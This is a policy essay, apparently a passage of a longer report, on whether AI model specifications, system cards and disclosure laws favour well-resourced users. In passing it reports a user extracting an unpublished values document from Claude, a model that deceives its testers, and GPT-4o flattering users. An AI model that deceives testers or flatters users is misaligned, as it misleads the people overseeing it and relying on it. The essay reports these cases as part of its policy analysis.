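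OpenAI wrote its Model Spec mainly for people rather than for the model, and hopes that users and the wider public will debate it. It also acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. A user who studied the Spec to learn how ChatGPT should behave would still have to check whether it behaves that way. OpenAI has released a set of test scenarios for this purpose, which a developer can run but most users can't.

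### The argument and where it comes from

The claim that transparency-based governance favours sophisticated principals rests on four premises:

1. Disclosure protects the people who act on it.
2. The ability to act on it rises with money, knowledge and staff.
3. The benefit stays with those who act.
4. Nothing else protects everyone else.

If all four premises are true, disclosure widens the gap between sophisticated principals and everyone else, who remain exposed. Concluding that disclosure makes anyone worse off than before would take a further premise, such as that legislators required disclosure instead of banning a harmful practice, or that everyone pays for documents only a few people use.

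The second premise comes mainly from "Why the 'Haves' Come Out Ahead", a 1974 essay by the American legal scholar Marc Galanter. It divides the parties to legal disputes into one-shotters, who rarely go to court, and repeat players, such as insurers and landlords. Repeat players have specialists on hand, know the officials and can draft the next contract with the last dispute in mind. They can also "play for rules" by settling cases that might set a bad precedent and fighting those that might set a good one. When the Australian government cancelled Madeleine Masterton's Robodebt after she sued, it avoided a ruling on the whole scheme, whatever its motive.

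Galanter thought better legal rules would do little for one-shotters, who rarely use the courts, unless they could organise into groups that were repeat players themselves. A company that gives an AI assistant to 10,000 employees is a repeat player. It can collect the assistant's failures and raise them with the developer at the next contract renewal, while a person who gets one bad answer has no other failures to point to.

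Courts do favour the stronger side, but perhaps not by much. Stanton Wheeler and colleagues (1987) examined nearly 6,000 cases in American state supreme courts between 1870 and 1970 and found that stronger parties had an advantage of only about five percentage points. This is weak evidence against Galanter, because the weakest one-shotters would have given up long before their case reached a supreme court.

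In their 2014 book *More Than You Wanted to Know*, Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that mandated disclosure, one of the most common forms of regulation in the United States, routinely fails. It works only if lawmakers choose the right information, companies present it well, and people notice, understand and use it while facing hundreds of other disclosures. They also call it unfair, because everybody pays for it through higher prices but educated people are better able to use it. Legislators like it anyway because it looks like action and costs the government almost nothing, so it can take the place of stronger rules.

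Their two complaints are in tension, because if nobody reads disclosures, sophisticated principals gain no more from them than anyone else. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen found in 2014 that only one or two in every 1,000 people shopping for software online opened the licence agreement, and most of those who did spent too little time on it to read much. Disclosure favours the sophisticated only if some people use it well while most don't. Smith and colleagues' figures for builders and users fit this pattern better than the software licence findings do.

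### Does acting on a disclosure help, and who can do it?

Expertise doesn't guarantee that people will use a disclosure well. Smith and colleagues cite an earlier study in which data scientists trusted the output of popular explanation tools too much and misused them. Disclosures can also be inaccurate. A system card can be out of date, and a specification describes how a system is meant to behave, which may differ from how it does. The first premise therefore needs qualifying, because disclosure protects people who act on it only if it is accurate and they can do something useful in response. A business can switch to another model, but an employee told to use the current one may have no choice, even if they understand its system card perfectly.

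The second premise holds for many rights over automated decisions, though less uniformly than Galanter's essay suggests. In Europe, people with more schooling were much more likely to know their data rights, and American fraud victims in poorer areas were less likely to complain. But Medicaid members appealed more often than the better-off people in Medicare Advantage, probably partly because the programmes work differently.

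AI assistants may weaken the premise further, because anyone can ask a free chatbot to summarise a system card. But users still have to know that the card exists, and they may be asking a model about the company that made it. According to the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, the law professor points out that the constitution doesn't settle how Claude's expected loyalty to Anthropic affects its answers to users who want to compare it with competitors.

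### When one reader protects everybody

Some companies can't tell which customers read the small print, so they have to treat them all alike. Suppose a firm earns €50 from each customer, and a fairer practice would cost it €2 per customer. A share s of customers reads the disclosures and will leave if the firm is unfair. The fair firm earns €48 per customer and the unfair one earns €50 × (1 − s), so fairness pays if s is above 4%. With a margin of m and a cost of c, the condition is

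s > c/m.

If the informed-minority argument holds, a few careful readers protect everybody else, and the third premise of the case that transparency favours sophisticated principals fails. But when only one or two people in 1,000 read what is disclosed, as with software licences, the argument holds only if fairness costs almost nothing to provide.

Transparency also fails to protect other people if the firm can treat each reader of its disclosures separately. A large customer can negotiate a contract that limits what an AI developer does with the customer's data, but this doesn't protect ordinary users. If the customer discovers that the model invents drug doses and the developer retrains it, every user benefits. The third premise is therefore fairly convincing for contracts and settings, but much less so for faults in a model that millions of people share.

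Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil compared eighteen transparency policies in their 2007 book *Full Disclosure*. They found that disclosure works when people use it in their routine decisions and the disclosing organisations notice and respond to the changes in those decisions. A favourite example is the hygiene grade that Los Angeles restaurants have had to display since 1998. Diners can read it at a glance, and cleaner kitchens also help people who never looked. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie estimated in 2003 that the grades cut hospital admissions for food poisoning by about 20%. But Daniel Ho and colleagues reported in 2019 that a salmonella outbreak had inflated the earlier figures, and that the apparent effect disappeared once they allowed for it.

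Drinking water regulation provides better evidence. Federal rules from 1998 required larger water suppliers to send their customers a yearly quality report by post. Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead found in 2008 that this reduced suppliers' violations of water standards in Massachusetts by 30% to 44%. Hardly anyone can switch to another water supplier, and many customers presumably threw the report away. The suppliers seem to have improved because they had to put their violations in writing, and all their customers got the cleaner water.

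System cards don't meet Fung, Graham and Weil's conditions very well. Few people see one when they choose a chatbot, and job applicants don't choose the employer's software. Pressure is more likely to come from journalists, researchers and regulators, who can act for people who don't read the cards. Willison recounts that in late 2025 Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce much of an unpublished document describing its values. Anthropic confirmed that it had used the document in training, and the following January it published a full constitution, which anyone can read without the unusual skill it took to extract the earlier text.

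Even when disclosure helps everybody, it can widen the gap between them. Suppose a wrong decision costs a person €1,000, and consider the average loss that remains after some people have won a remedy:

| | Chance of a wrong decision | Chance of a remedy, well-resourced | Chance of a remedy, others | Average loss, well-resourced | Average loss, others | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 10% | 20% | 5% | €80 | €95 | €15 |
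| Disclosure, same error rate | 10% | 50% | 10% | €50 | €90 | €40 |
| Disclosure that also halves errors | 5% | 50% | 10% | €25 | €45 | €20 |

Both groups gain from disclosure in this example, and deterrence helps the second group far more than its own remedies do. But the error rate would have to fall by 62.5%, to 3.75%, for the gap between them to return to €15. Deterrence on the scale of the Massachusetts water reports would make nearly everyone better off but leave the gap wider than at the start.

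### Does anything else protect people?

The fourth premise is false as a general claim about automated decisions. Article 22 of the GDPR is a prohibition in principle, discrimination law applies whether or not the victim has read an explanation, and a human rights group's complaint led to Uber's fine. Few campaigners want to rely on transparency alone. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Algorithmic Decision Making* (2026), for example, also calls for due process and impact assessments.

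The premise that AI is governed through transparency is closer to the truth for AI models. SB 53 forbids developers to lie about catastrophic risks or about whether they follow their own frameworks, but it doesn't limit how much risk a framework may accept. Companies provide most of the protections for ordinary users. Anthropic doesn't let operators use Claude to deceive users in ways that harm them, or have it deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. Claude should always be willing to tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere. If Claude behaves as intended, users get these protections without reading Anthropic's constitution for it, but Anthropic can change them.

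Supporters of transparency laws often see them as a first step. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for future regulation without freezing the technology. Ben-Shahar and Schneider would expect legislators to stop at transparency. The record so far is mixed. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later, but Illinois then added compulsory audits.

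When California regulated dismissals by software, it did the opposite of what critics of disclosure would predict. Governor Newsom vetoed the first "No Robo Bosses" bill in October 2025, partly because of its "unfocused notification requirements", as HR Dive reported. The version he signed in September 2026 kept the duty to have a human check dismissals but dropped the duty to tell workers in advance which systems their employer uses, according to the SmarterArticles blog post *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026).

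Companies also disclose less when nobody requires them to. Smith and colleagues cite a Stanford index that scores developers on 100 indicators of transparency. The average score fell by 17 points between 2024 and 2025, though the index's makers had changed some indicators, so the real decline may be smaller. The drop still suggests that without legal duties to disclose, even sophisticated principals would have less to read.

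### From refused loans to the alignment of AI models

Nearly all the evidence on who complains, appeals and wins concerns decisions about individuals. The evidence on the transparency of AI models consists mainly of published documents, such as specifications and system cards, and surveys like Smith and colleagues'. Nobody seems to have measured whether publishing these documents leads to better results for some users than for others.

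Research findings on attention and skill should apply to both AI constitutions and system cards. People who don't open a privacy policy are unlikely to read a 26,000-word constitution. They also have less to prompt them to read a system card than a refusal letter, because a company publishes the card on the day it launches a model rather than after a decision about them.

The evidence on who benefits is harder to apply to alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. A successful appeal usually helps one person, for example by getting them a loan, but alignment, like the Massachusetts water supply, can benefit many people at once. If a researcher reads a system card, finds that a model deceives its testers and persuades the developer to fix it, people who have never heard of the model are safer too. The appeal studies therefore give little reason to think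 that disclosure about catastrophic risks protects only the sophisticated.

They are more relevant when a model's principals want different things. If an operator's instructions conflict with a user's goals, Claude should generally follow the operator, unless this would mean harming the user, deceiving her in damaging ways or crossing certain other lines. An operator can test where those lines are and adjust its instructions, whereas a user who suspects that an assistant is steering her towards an expensive product has only one conversation as evidence. OpenAI promises never to use hidden instructions to compromise the model's objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT, but the promise doesn't cover what other businesses build with its models.

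Feedback could also favour sophisticated principals. A developer can fix only the faults it knows about, and large customers are well placed to report theirs. Ordinary users do have some influence. OpenAI has changed its specification many times in response to the public, and in April 2025 it withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days after users complained that the model flattered them. But flattery is easy to notice, while a slight bias towards one product, like the one that takes 780 answers to detect, would probably draw complaints only from people who test for it.

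Developers also have a reason not to publish everything. Applicants can game a lending rule once they know it, and people who want to misuse a model can learn from its safety rules. Anthropic gives Claude some further guidelines but does not publish all of them, and says they may cover subjects such as specific methods of attack. Shany finds the constitution's account of these guidelines brief and abstract. A regulator or auditor could read the guidelines confidentially, which would protect ordinary users without informing attackers.

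### Measures that ask less of the person

Simplifying notices is the smallest change. In a study published in 2015, Saurabh Bhargava and Dayanand Manoli worked with the American tax authority to test this on 35,050 people who seemed eligible for a tax credit for low-paid workers but hadn't claimed it after a first reminder. About 14% claimed after a second letter much like the first, about 23% after a shorter and clearer one, and about 31% when the clear letter also stated how much money they might receive. Messages meant to reduce stigma made no difference.

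These people had already filed a tax return, so they only had to complete a short form and send it back. Elizabeth Linos and colleagues later sent letters and text messages to about a million Californians, many of whom would have had to file a full return to get the credit, and found no effect on claims. A clearer refusal letter is therefore likely to work best if it makes the next step as easy as returning a short form. For instance, it could list the recorded income and debts, with a box beside each figure to tick if it is wrong. The applicant with someone else's loan in her file could then object without knowing any law.

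Under automatic review, the person affected wouldn't have to object. Medicare Advantage's independent review is automatic only after a first appeal. Reviewing all 4.1 million of the programme's denials from 2024 would cost $205 million, at half an hour each and $100 an hour. If 13% of the denials were wrong, as in the 2019 audit, that would be about $385 for each wrong denial caught, or $770 if the reviewers caught only half of them. This is a small sum compared with the price of cancer treatment, but far too much to spend on reviewing the refusal of a $40 blood test. Agencies could review all refusals involving large sums and a random sample of the rest, which would also provide the missing figures on how many unappealed decisions are wrong.

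Reviewers who see only the original record will repeat its mistakes, and insurers would pass the cost on to all their members. Another objection is that a person with a strong and urgent case might have to wait behind thousands of people who wouldn't have appealed.

Another option is to put the burden of proof on whoever made the decision. Suppose an employer dismisses 100 workers on the advice of its software, and 20 of the dismissals are wrong. In 30 cases, six wrong and 24 justified, neither side can prove its point. If every worker objects and has to prove the mistake, 14 of the wrong dismissals are reversed and six stand. If the employer has to prove that each dismissal was justified, all 20 wrong ones are reversed, but so are 24 justified ones. Employers could reduce that number by keeping better records. Shifting the burden still doesn't help workers who don't object, so if only half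 of the workers object, about ten of the wrong dismissals stand.

California's SB 947 deals with this by putting the burden on employers before the dismissal. From July 2027, employers may not discipline or dismiss a worker solely on the basis of an automated system. If they rely primarily on one, a person must first corroborate its output, and they may not use any output that this person can't corroborate (CDF Labor Law, *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger*, 2026). The worker then gets a notice naming a contact person and can ask for a description of her data. Some workers are exempt if their union contract expressly waives the law and gives them certain other protections.

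The required review may be a weaker check than it sounds. A California Legislature analysis describes an earlier version of the bill as requiring an independent investigation. According to CDF Labor Law, the final bill lets the reviewer corroborate the output with either the data that produced it or other relevant information. Suppose a warehouse system flags a worker for 40 idle minutes that she spent helping an injured colleague. The scanner log would corroborate the flag, but the reviewer would learn what happened only by talking to someone who was there.

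Enforcement is another weak point. Workers can't sue under the law, according to legal scholar Robin Feldman, quoted in SmarterArticles, and a violation can bring a $500 penalty. If a proper review costs $200 in staff time, the penalty alone makes the review worthwhile only for employers who see at least a 40% chance of getting caught without one. The Labor Commissioner can also order reinstatement, which costs an employer much more. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the law because of the compliance costs and potential penalties.

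Colorado is still writing the rules for its new law. In an October comment, Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, proposed that companies record, at the time of each review, what the human reviewer actually considered. According to Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, Thornhill also asked for reasons specific to the decision, such as that the applicant had four recorded months of experience and the employer wanted twelve. A regulator could use such records to check for rubber-stamping without waiting for an applicant to prove it, though employers would have more paperwork.

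For AI models, the closest equivalent is an audit. Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California considered yearly audits in an earlier version of SB 53, but the final law doesn't require them. According to a California State Assembly analysis, those audits would have started only in 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow. Illinois has given auditors two years less, so the first reports may be thin.

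Auditors also tend to please whoever pays them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors, many of whom reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories polluted less. Illinois could probably get more from its audits by copying those rules than by publishing longer reports. But an audit of catastrophic risks won't help someone discover that their credit file includes another person's loan.

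European regulators plan to examine automated decisions in hiring without waiting for individual complaints. In November 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) chose recruitment software as the subject of its 2027 coordinated action, according to its *EDPB adopts statement on review of the Republic of Korea adequacy*. National authorities will look at how employers that screen candidates automatically comply with Article 22 and the related right of access. Complaints alone would have been a poor way to find this problem. The Board chose an earlier subject, the right to erasure, partly because people often complain about it, according to Europrivacy's *EDPB identifies challenges hindering the full implementation of the right to erasure*.

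National authorities take part in joint GDPR actions voluntarily, and each has to find the staff. Twenty-five joined the 2026 action on how organisations inform people about their data, which combined formal investigations with fact-finding, according to Digital Watch's *EU watchdogs launch GDPR transparency sweep*. Fact-finding alone wouldn't get anyone's job application reconsidered, but an authority that opens a formal investigation can demand an employer's records on everyone its software rejected, including people who never suspected that software was involved.
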